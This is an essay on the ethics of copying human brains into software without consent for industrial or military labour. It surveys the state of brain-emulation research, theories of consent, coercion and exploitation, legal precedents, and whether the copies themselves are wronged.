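# Uploading human minds without consent for industrial and military use: who is wronged, what a partial mind's moral status is, and what its makers owe it

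## What forced uploading would involve and how far off it is

Forced uploading would mean copying a person's brain into software without their valid consent, then running all or part of the copy for someone else's purposes. Consent is valid when the person understands what they are agreeing to, is competent to decide and is free to refuse. Nobody can yet upload a human being. The idea comes mostly from science fiction and from philosophical writing about brain emulation. In the industrial and military versions, a company uploads people to get skilled labour without paying for it, or an armed force does so to control its machines.

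An emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes it from a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the memory trace reproduced from the writer's brain, or report that there was none.

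### From a brain to a program

Ideally the work begins while the brain is alive. Researchers record the activity of its neurons with electrodes, or with microscopes that pick up fluorescent indicators inside the cells. In animals they can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond. They need these recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check whether the model behaves as the brain did.

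The next stage destroys the brain. To map its wiring down to single synapses, the junctions between neurons, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it and cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick. They image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

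Electron microscopy captures the shapes of cells well but reveals little about their chemistry, such as which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line a membrane. These details determine how strongly one cell drives another. Expansion microscopy partly fills this gap by swelling the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, while keeping molecular labels in place.

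Modellers then write equations for each cell. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving from other cells, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and simulate how its ion channels open and close. The modellers adjust the parameters until the network reproduces the recorded activity, test it against recordings they held back, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

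A company that scanned someone in secret would have the brain sections but few or no recordings made while the person was alive, so it would have to infer how each cell behaved from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call that an unsolved problem.

### What software permits

A running emulation is a very large set of numbers, mainly the voltages of cells and the strengths of synapses, that a computer keeps updating. An operator can write those numbers to storage as a saved state, which does not run. From one saved state the operator can start a single running copy, called an instance, or ten thousand instances on as many machines, all with the same memories and in the middle of the same thought. The operator can pause an instance by stopping its clock, and nothing inside it registers the gap. The operator can also reset an instance by ending it and starting again from an earlier saved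 state. The emulation then has no memory of what happened after that save, though the operator keeps any work it produced.

Editing means changing the numbers, and the hard part is knowing which ones. Neuroscientists already do a crude version. In a 2024 model of fly courtship by Cowley and colleagues, each unit stands for a type of visual neuron. They set the activity of one unit at a time to zero to match real flies in which they had silenced that type. Removing a man's memories of his daughter while leaving his knowledge of circuit design intact would be far harder, because nobody can tell from a wiring diagram which synapses hold which memory.

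An operator might also run a partial emulation, in which some regions, faculties, memories or physical detail are missing or switched off. What remains would still depend on signals from the missing parts, so anyone who ran only a few regions of a human brain would have to supply a substitute for the rest, as modellers of animal brains have done. The Blue Brain Project injected noisy currents into its detailed model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex to stand in for connections from outside the region. A team at the Allen Institute surrounded its model of some 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex with 179,000 simpler ones, to keep the edge of the model from distorting the activity inside it.

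### Moral status, wronging and harming

Whether any of this matters to the emulation itself depends on whether it is conscious or sentient. A system is conscious if it has experiences, and sentient if some of those experiences feel good or bad. Some philosophers doubt that software could be either, however faithfully it copied a brain. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. A dog has at least some moral status, whereas a vandal who slashes a painting wrongs its owner, and perhaps the public, but not the painting itself.

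To harm someone is to make them worse off, and to wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to them. Either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street without wronging him. A surgeon who lets students practise an internal examination on an anaesthetised patient without asking her first wrongs her, even if she isn't injured and never finds out.

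In forced uploading, whether someone was wronged is often a separate question from whether they were harmed. The person scanned (the biological human whose brain was copied) may be dead before the first instance starts, which makes it hard to say how the emulation's work leaves him worse off. The emulation would not exist if nobody had made it, so if its existence is worth having, it is hard to explain how its makers could have wronged it by creating it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

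### Where the scenario comes from

In Ken Liu's short story "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" (2014), a girl named Maddie discovers that her dead father's mind has survived as software. Much of the distress in the story comes from concealment, because the family mourns him without knowing that a copy of him is running on a computer. The story opens a trilogy that the makers of the animated series *Pantheon* drew on, according to the blog review *Day 520* (2025).

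*Pantheon* spends more time on consent, which some of its characters give and others don't. Maddie's father, David Kim, is dying and agrees to an experimental scan, hoping to survive. His employer tells his widow that the scan failed but puts the emulation to work. Another engineer, Vinod Chanda, does not consent. His boss has him abducted and scanned alive, and the emulation then repeatedly works through what it believes is an ordinary day at the office.

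*Lena* (2021), a story by qntm, the pen name of Sam Hughes, is written as an encyclopaedia article from the future. It describes a brain image that researchers at the University of New Mexico make in 2031 from a living neurology graduate, Miguel Álvarez Acevedo. Nothing in the story suggests that they forced him. For years he, or later an organisation he founded, approves each copy of the file. Then it emerges that people are copying and running the image without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts decide that he has no right to control its use. Operators go on using the image for menial labour on an enormous scale.

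In these plots, agreeing to be scanned is different from agreeing to every later use of the scan. Acevedo accepts the scan and the early copying but objects to later use. Kim accepts the scan as a chance of survival, but that does not mean agreeing to work for the company that offered it. Only Chanda is forced from the start. The scanning method also affects who can object. Acevedo lives for another 42 years after his scan, so he can go to court over the image. Scanning by slicing the brain would kill the person, leaving only relatives to object, and only if they knew.

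### The dying engineer

An invented case can leave out the plots and specify the quantities. An engineer who designs circuits is dying, and his employer scans his brain without his consent and without telling him or his family. With any current method of mapping synapses, the scan would have to take place after his death or would kill him. The company builds two products from the data.

Version A is an emulation of the whole brain with its personal memories suppressed. It still knows how to design circuits, which is its job. Each day for 100 days, the company starts 1,000 instances from the same saved state, runs each for eight subjective hours (eight hours as an instance would experience them, if it experiences anything), keeps the designs and deletes the instance. That makes 100,000 instances and 800,000 subjective hours, which is about 91 years of continuous running, or 400 years of full-time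 work at 2,000 hours a year. No instance remembers a previous shift, since each starts from the same saved state.

Version B contains only the brain regions that handle vision, spatial judgement and movement. The company sells it to an armed force, which uses it to guide weapons. Its visual input comes from the weapon's sensors, and artificial signals have to replace those the missing regions would have supplied.

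### How near the technology is

Neither version could be built today. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey describes the state of the field in 2025, count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete nervous system, with about ten datasets from different animals | Basic crawling and sensing |
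| Fruit fly (adult) | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain model that predicts some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Separate pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very large networks with approximate wiring |

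The worm is the best reason for caution about emulating a brain from a map of its connections. White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work on sections from five animals, and nearly four decades later nobody had a faithful emulation of it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can demonstrate basic locomotion. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl and some simple sensory responses. In 2023, Randi and colleagues found part of the explanation when they stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses.

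Work on flies has gone better. Proofreading the map of a female fly's brain took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron, compared with more than 11 hours per neuron in an earlier effort on the same species. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a running model of some 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They fitted a single free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in one neuron that extends the proboscis. The model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, then matched experiment in 91 per cent of 164 cases, which is striking for so simple a model. But its neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the slower chemical signalling by which hunger or arousal changes what an animal does.

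#### The fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

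The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu, who worked on the demonstration and co-wrote the 2025 survey. Other groups had published the body and the model of the visual system. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a handful of the descending neurons that carry commands towards the body (a real fly has more than 1,000), and moves the body. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and the leg movements come from controllers trained to imitate walking flies. Eon Systems concedes that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'", since it hardly affects behaviour, and that learning and internal states are largely missing.

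Critics objected to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model produces most of the behaviour. The body model can already walk and groom, so the brain model acts as a switch between routines, and even a random signal could produce something that looked like a fly. The foundation wants validation to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, and asks whether the model carries an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* questions how the brain model could control a body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and says many fly neuroscientists had thought the goal decades away. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, complained publicly that he had warned it against the claim, according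 to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. In the same article, Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the real motor neurons could not be traced.

The critics have the stronger case, and most of their evidence comes from the company's own account. The demonstration shows that a wiring diagram with very simple neurons can select among a few behaviours in a closed loop, but not that the model works internally as a fly's brain does, which an emulation requires. The test about individual memories matters most for human uploading, because a model of a generic brain would be useless to a company that wanted a particular engineer's skill.

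#### Mice and humans

*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon Systems wants to fully emulate a mouse brain within two years. The state of brain mapping in 2025 makes that hard to believe. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from a cell. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, about two or three per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a laboratory would need 40 to 50 multi-beam microscopes to image a whole mouse brain in five years, and one current project uses two. Recording the brain's activity is harder still. The best methods record about a million neurons near the surface, twice a second, and light scatters too much in deeper tissue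 for any foreseeable technique to record every neuron.

The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Both figures are rough. They could be too low because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish, or too high because automated tracing is improving quickly.

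The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Images of it take up 1,400 terabytes, and software identified about 16,000 cells in them. The original release included 104 cells that experts had proofread, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Images of a whole brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Even a finished map would lack most of the chemistry that sets the strength of each connection. Recordings from living people could not supply the missing information, since a single probe inserted during surgery picks up only about 100 neurons at once.

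Computing power is not the main obstacle. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a network of 68 billion neurons, about the number in the human cerebellum, on a Japanese supercomputer. They built it from average cell densities and general anatomy, so it did not model any particular person's cerebellum. Memory and the speed of the links between processors limit machines at this scale more than computing power does.

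A company could build version B years before version A by mapping only a few brain regions, but how much work this would save depends on which regions it needs. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume but holds about 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons, so a weapon controller that included it would have four-fifths of the engineer's neurons.

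## The scan: how the person copied is wronged

A company that scans someone's brain without consent can violate several claims. People have claims to their lives, to not having their bodies touched or opened without permission, and to control over who has access to their thoughts and memories. They may also have a claim to have the living follow their wishes about their remains, though this is more controversial. A scan that destroys a living brain violates the first three. A secret scan that left the person healthy would take only the contents of his mind, and he might never notice. If the person is scanned after death, it is unclear whether there is anyone left to wrong.

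### A scan that kills

Cutting a living brain into sections kills the person, so a company that does it without consent commits homicide, whatever it later does with the data. It is no defence that the engineer had only days to live. A nurse who smothers a patient an hour before his illness would have killed him still kills him, and takes an hour that was his.

The company risked the engineer's life without asking him, which was wrong even if he survived as the emulation that now has his memories and character. One defence of the company is that he did survive, a claim that some theories of personal identity support and others reject. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article about the philosopher Anders Sandberg's paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), compares even a voluntary scan of this kind to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

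Taking the engineer's data wrongs him further. If the company had killed him and then lost the images, it would have taken his life and opened his skull. By keeping and running the images, it also takes his memories, including things other people told him in confidence.

Consent would matter, but it would not settle whether a fatal scan is permissible. Most legal systems do not accept a victim's consent as a defence to homicide, though some countries permit assisted dying under strict conditions. The Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids any experiment that its organisers have reason to expect will kill the subject, except "perhaps" when doctors experiment on themselves. A company that wanted to scan willing patients while they were alive would therefore have to argue that the scan was a treatment or a form of assisted dying.

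### What the person would have to agree to

Valid consent requires understanding, competence and freedom to refuse. It is also limited in scope, because people agree to particular acts by particular people for particular purposes. A patient who lets a surgeon remove her appendix has not agreed to lose a kidney in the same operation.

A person scanned by force has not consented, as when Vinod Chanda's boss in *Pantheon* has him abducted and scanned. Nor has a person scanned in secret, since nobody can agree to a scan he doesn't know about. The company can't justify the scan by guessing that he would have said yes. Doctors may act on such a guess when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they do it for the patient's sake and because he could die if they waited, whereas the company scans people to get circuit designs.

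Deceit is less simple because the victim does say yes. A lie about the make of the scanner probably wouldn't invalidate his consent, but a lie about the purpose of the scan means that he agreed to something other than what the company did, as happened to David Kim in the same series. A company can also mislead by being vague. Someone who signs a form allowing "research and development" would be unlikely to guess that it meant starting 1,000 copies of him every morning.

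Pain, drugs and confusion can undermine a dying person's competence, and hope can make him mistake a small chance for a large one. If his employer is asking for consent, he may also worry about his family's health insurance or pension. These vulnerabilities don't rule out consent. Dying people make wills and refuse treatment, and doctors respect those decisions after checking that the patient understands them.

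### "Upload or die"

Suppose the company does ask for the engineer's consent. It tells him that it will scan him only if he agrees that his emulation will work for it. He signs because the alternative is to die of his illness.

Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat would leave someone worse off than that course if he refused, and an offer would leave him better off if he accepted. "Expected" can mean what would probably have happened or what morally ought to have happened. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what the owner owes the slave. Nozick thought the moral standard should govern that case.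 He also imagined a man drowning far from shore and a boatman who will save him only if he promises to pay $10,000. If the boatman had a duty to save the man anyway, the proposal is a threat to let him drown.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) develops the moral standard into a theory in which a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves him no acceptable alternative and the person making it has no right to do what he threatens. A patient who will die without an amputation has no acceptable alternative, but the surgeon threatens nothing, so the patient's consent is valid.

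Whether the company coerces the engineer therefore depends on what it already owed him. If it poisoned him, or if his health plan entitles him to a drug that the company withholds until he signs, it coerces him. If no treatment exists and nobody owes him a scan, the company has given him an additional option.

It may still exploit him. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argued that one side can take unfair advantage of the other even in a deal that both enter willingly and gain from. He suggested comparing the price with what a competitive market would produce. Suppose the scan and emulation cost $5 million and the engineer's work is worth $50 an hour. A company with rivals would have to settle for about 100,000 hours plus a normal profit. Version A works 800,000 hours, mostly because he has no alternative. He would also be promising labour that the emulation would perform, and it is doubtful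 that his signature could bind the emulation.

The company can answer that it was free to walk away. If leaving the engineer to die would have wronged nobody, it is puzzling how a deal he prefers to death could be worse, a puzzle Wertheimer took seriously. One reply is that being free to refuse a deal doesn't make the company free to set any terms. A restaurant may close on Mondays, but if it opens, it may not turn away customers of one race. I find this convincing about the company's conduct, but it is a weak reason to ban the offer and leave the engineer with nothing. Limiting the hours and uses would make more sense.

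It is harder to say whether the scan benefits the engineer at all than whether the price is fair. Kenneth Hayworth, the adviser who warned Eon Systems against its upload claim, argues in *Killed by Bad Philosophy* that the wiring of the brain is the seat of the self, so people who reject preservation and uploading die of ignorance and superstition. If he is right, the scan saves the engineer's life. If the emulation would be a new person who remembers the engineer's life, the engineer dies either way, and a scan before death only makes him die sooner. If a salesman presents Hayworth's view as settled fact, the patient signs without understanding what he is buying. An offer to "upload or die" can be fair, but only if the company admits that the patient may die even if he is uploaded.

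### The secret scan that leaves no trace

This case assumes an imaginary scanner that leaves the brain intact. Suppose the engineer is healthy and retired, and goes to hospital for a routine head scan, during which the machine also records every synapse. The company runs version A on an isolated computer, keeps the designs, erases everything else and tells nobody. The engineer goes home and lives exactly as he would have done, without losing any money, work or sleep.

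*Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) quotes a similar case invented by the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, yet he has clearly wronged you. Ripstein argues in *Private Wrongs* that each person alone is in charge of his or her own body and property, so he wronged you by deciding for you who could sleep in your bed.

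Courts have long taken this view of land. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), excerpted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it without marking a tree. Like the company, he had come to make a map. The court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, although the damages may depend on what the intruder does. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, argues that the law should not protect things better than persons. On that view, it would be odd for the law to forbid surveying a field without permission but allow scanning a brain without it.

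But the surveyor walked onto the land, while the only thing that entered the engineer's head was a scan he had agreed to. American courts have been reluctant to extend trespass to things that cannot be touched. According to *Property and Projection*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, two courts refused to help owners after other people projected images onto their buildings, because light is intangible and the projections caused no economic harm.

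A better comparison is a nurse who photographs a sleeping patient's diary and puts it back. She had permission to be in the room, and the patient still has the diary, but she gained access to its contents without consent. The company might reply that it suppressed version A's personal memories and used only the engineer's skill, which a colleague could have picked up by watching him. But a colleague learns what the engineer chooses to show, whereas the company had everything in its saved state and alone decided what to suppress.

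#### How a harmless act can be a serious wrong

Ripstein's explanation has trouble distinguishing serious violations from trivial ones. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* points out that smoke from a neighbour's fire may land on your skin and create a tiny risk of irritation. If every unauthorised contact violated a powerful right, nobody could light a fire without asking everyone downwind. Sobel calls this the Problem of Trivial Infringements. The rule that each person is in charge of his own body does not by itself explain why copying someone's brain is worse than letting smoke reach his skin.

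Interests might explain the difference, but the engineer's interests seem unaffected. David Owens answers that people have an interest in certain acts wronging them unless they consent. Healey objects that this only renames what needs explaining. If someone claimed that a woman wrongs a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an interest in her not singing it, we would want to know how her singing made his life worse. Owens also holds that such interests ground wrongs only where a social convention supports them. No society has a convention about brain copies, so on his account the first company to make one might not wrong the person copied in this way, unless existing conventions about bodies and privacy already covered it.

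Healey suggests dropping the assumption that an act wrongs someone only if it sets back their interests on that occasion. He illustrates this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected. Everyone has strong reasons to reject a principle that lets anyone copy a brain whenever the owner will not find out. A copy could reveal passwords, medical secrets and confidences, or let its holder practise manipulating the original. Under such a principle, anyone having a hospital brain scan would have to wonder whether they were being copied. Asking first would be a small burden on the company by comparison. It would be unreasonable to reject a principle permitting ordinary fires, because banning them would burden everyone to prevent a trivial risk.

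Gardner defends property in *Ripstein on Private Authority*. He argues that owners sometimes use their authority stupidly, but a system that gives it to them may still produce less waste and cruelty than the alternatives. A rule that people control copies of their own brains could likewise be justified even though some people would refuse for petty reasons.

Even if the company's computer was isolated and none of these dangers arose, the company could not in practice have been sure of that. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, accept that taking an undue moral risk can wrong someone even when no harm results. In a thought experiment where the risk is zero, the argument that the engineer was wronged rests on Scanlon's kind of argument or on Healey's further suggestion that people have a direct interest in control, which the copying sets back whether or not they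 notice. Someone who thinks that every wrong must make its victim worse off can reject both, but must then say that a surgeon whose students examine an anaesthetised patient without her permission does not wrong her if she never learns of it. That seems harder to believe than that the company wronged the engineer.

The wrong would be smaller if little of the person copied remained in the product. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation that starts from averages across the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. If a company added one stolen scan to those averages, it would still have taken the scan without permission, but nobody could learn about that person's marriage by questioning the emulation.

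### A scan after death

Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes once blood stops flowing, so a company that wants good data has a reason to begin scanning as soon as doctors declare death, or slightly before. Transplant surgeons have the same reason to start early, so the rules bar those who will remove the organs from declaring the donor dead. Without a similar rule for scanning, a company could kill someone by starting early and claim that the person was already dead.

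If the engineer really is dead, the company could defend itself with Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us, because we never exist at the same time as our own death. On this view, the engineer no longer exists to be harmed when the company cuts up the remains, and only living people can have a complaint.

George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) replies that the victim is the man as he was before he died, whose wishes a later act can defeat. Pitcher denied that this requires any effect to travel back in time. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he argued that if the world blew up during the next president's term, that would make it true that Reagan was already the second-to-last president. Similarly, the scan makes it true that the engineer, while alive, was a man whose employer would one day use his mind against his wishes. Joel Feinberg adopted this account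 in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harming someone as setting back his interests, and held that some interests, such as those in a good name or in the fate of one's children, can be set back after death.

An Epicurean can accept that new facts become true of the dead but deny that these facts are bad for them. Reagan's life, for example, would have gone no worse if he had had only one successor. The secret scan already answers the objection that the engineer never felt anything, since he felt nothing in that case either. The objection that he no longer exists is stronger. Still, someone who promises a dying friend to burn her letters and then sells them seems to betray the friend, and not only her heirs. Pitcher's account explains that reaction, but an Epicurean has to show why it is mistaken.

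The account protects only interests that the person had. An engineer who wrote "do not copy my brain" plainly had an interest in not being copied. Someone who paid for brain preservation in the hope of revival wanted to be scanned, but not to be put to work as version A. Most people have never considered being emulated, but many care about their privacy and about whom they work for, and emulating them would violate those wishes. The argument from defeated wishes fails for a person who would not have minded, though the company could not know that without asking.

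Existing law gives some weight to people's wishes about their remains. Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which American states have adopted in various versions, relatives generally cannot override a person's recorded refusal to donate. If the person left no instructions, relatives can donate the body for transplantation, therapy, research or education, but not for designing an employer's circuits. In August 2026, ABC News' *Harvard agrees to pay $53 million to settle lawsuits* reported the university's agreement with families of donors whose body parts were stolen from its medical school's morgue. Because the families brought the suits, the payment does not show that the law recognises a wrong to the dead donors.

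### What the research codes require

The first point of the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947, makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and excludes force, fraud, deceit, duress and "over-reaching". The last term fits an employer who bargains hard with a dying man. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment has a personal duty to check the consent, so a scanner technician could not leave it to the company's lawyers. The Code therefore rules out forced, secret and deceitful scans of living people, but only if the scan is an experiment. The first human scans certainly would be, but a company that had already done ten thousand could claim that the process was now manufacturing and that the Code no longer applied.

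The Code's ninth point lets subjects end an experiment once they feel physically or mentally unable to continue. A person can't use that freedom after a destructive scan has begun, or during a scan he doesn't know about. If he survives, his part ends when he leaves the scanner, but the company can go on experimenting with the data. The Code does not settle whether his right to stop covers those later experiments, and a demand to delete a running copy would raise the question of what its makers owe the copy.

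Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, bans torture and also bans medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without free consent. States may not suspend the article even in a public emergency, so an armed force could not use a war to justify experimental scans without consent. The committee that monitors the treaty also expects states to protect people from abuse by private parties, which would include companies. However, the treaty does not define experimentation, and enforcement varies. The United States ratified it with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, so people generally cannot sue under them directly in American courts.

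The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association revised in 2024, deals more directly with data, calling for consent to the collection, storage and foreseeable secondary use of identifiable data and biological material. Few things could identify a person better than a copy of his memories. The declaration also calls for someone independent to seek consent when a possible participant depends on the researcher, which would exclude a doctor employed by the engineer's company. But it is professional guidance rather than law, and it allows an ethics committee to approve secondary research on stored data when consent is impossible or impracticable. A company that already held a dead man's brain images might try to use this exception for research, though not for production. American federal research rules protect the dead even less, because they define a human subject as a living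 individual.

### Stanley, Moore and Lacks

James Stanley, an American army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing against chemical weapons. The army secretly gave him LSD. He said he suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it afterwards. He learned about the drug in 1975, when the army wrote to invite him to a follow-up study. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court held that he could not claim damages for a violation of his constitutional rights, because his injuries arose from activity incident to military service. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, citing the Nuremberg Code.

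A soldier whose own army secretly scanned his brain would probably face the same barrier. The Court did not approve the experiment, though. Its ruling applies to service members, so it would not stop a civilian engineer or his estate from suing the company that made version B.

John Moore's case is closer to the industrial one. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen in 1976 to treat leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, then used his cells to develop a patented cell line, while Moore kept travelling from Seattle to give samples that he believed were for his own care. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court refused to let him sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, partly because it feared that ownership claims over cells would hinder research. It did let him sue Golde for obtaining his consent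 without disclosing Golde's research and financial interests.

In California, a doctor who scanned a patient for profit would owe the same disclosure, but an employer would not owe it on that ground, because the court tied the duty to the physician-patient relationship. Whether someone could own his brain scan is more open than the result suggests. Moore compared his cells to a name or a face, and the court answered that the proteins of commercial interest have the same structure in everybody, which is not true of an engineer's memories and judgement. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg raised illegal copying of digital minds and ownership of brain scans.

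Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour in 1951 without her knowledge. She died that year at 31, without ever having a chance to sue. The cells kept dividing in the laboratory, and companies used them to develop products for decades. Her estate settled with Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2023 and with Novartis in February 2026, according to WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells*. The estate's lawyers at Seeger Weiss report that it has since resolved its suit against Viatris, while the one against Ultragenyx continues. The terms of all three settlements are secret.

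The estate's legal theory would suit a secret scan well. The estate accuses the companies of unjust enrichment, a claim based on what they gained rather than what Lacks lost, and it sought Novartis's full net profits from the cell line. An engineer whose life went on undisturbed could make the same kind of claim to the profits from his copy. His claim might still succeed if he brought it years later. Greene, in *Novartis règle discrètement le litige concernant Henrietta Lacks*, notes that a federal judge in Maryland declined in 2025 to dismiss the estate's claims as too old. But that ruling only let the claims proceed, and private settlements create no precedent. No court has yet ruled that a company must hand over what it earned from Lacks's cells, let alone from a copy of someone's mind.

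## Whether the copy is wronged by being made

By starting version A, the company may wrong version A as well as the engineer. Suppose version A is conscious and others can owe it what they owe a person. If version A is the engineer, the company scanned it without its consent. If it is somebody new, the company scanned the engineer, not version A, and can claim to have given version A the only life it could have had.

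### Who the copy is

On the psychological view of personal identity, an old woman is the same person as the girl in a photograph because overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them. The chains have to overlap because people forget. In 1785, Thomas Reid imagined a general who remembered his bravery as a young officer but had forgotten a boyhood beating that he still remembered when he was an officer.

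On this view, a single emulation that carried on from the engineer's last thoughts would be the engineer, so it could complain that the company had scanned it without asking. If he had agreed to the scan, the emulation would have agreed too. But it could still withdraw that consent, just as a patient who agrees to a course of treatment may later refuse to continue.

Version A lacks the engineer's personal memories but keeps his character and skills. A man who wakes from an accident with no memory of his life is still the same man, though someone who thinks that only memory makes a person the same over time could conclude that version A isn't the engineer. It would be strange if a company could remove its victim's complaint by erasing his memories. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that an emulation could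 also end up with something like amnesia because even a careful reconstruction could miss synapses.

Running many instances makes it harder to say that any of them is the engineer. If two instances were both the engineer, they would have to be the same person, yet they run on different machines and design different circuits. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone who divides in this way is identical to neither of the resulting people. He thought this hardly mattered, because each has the psychological connections that make survival worth wanting. On Parfit's account, none of the 1,000 instances would strictly be the engineer, but each would be as closely connected to him as a lone emulation would be. It seems to follow that each could press his complaint about the scan, since otherwise a lone instance would lose the complaint as soon as an operator started a second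 instance.

Supporters of branching identity avoid this oddity by allowing one person to continue as several, who become distinct once they separate. In the case of the secret scan, the engineer who went home from hospital and every instance of version A would share the same past, and each could truthfully say that the company had scanned him. All of them would have signed any form the engineer signed before the scan, but if he found out afterwards and forgave the company, he would forgive it only on his own behalf.

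Others regard the copy as a new person with inherited memories. It might seem to remember lying down in the scanner, but it did not exist then, so the company never scanned it. The engineer's consent could not have bound it either, just as a man cannot sign an employment contract for his adult twin.

The biological view leads to the same two answers. It holds that each of us is a living human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. A program is not an organism, so version A could not be the engineer, however exact the copy. It might still be a person of another kind. Some philosophers think identity depends on a further fact beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. If they are right, no test of the emulation could show whether the engineer had survived as version A, or whether his consent was also version A's.

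### What specialists believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of academic philosophers around the world, 23 per cent of whom completed it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them.

| Who answered | What they considered | Survival | Not survival | Other or unsure |
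|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 philosophers, 2020 | A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| About 1,600 philosophers, 2020 | A teletransporter rebuilds the person from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| 22 biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Emulation as a way of reviving themselves | 73% | 23% | 5% |

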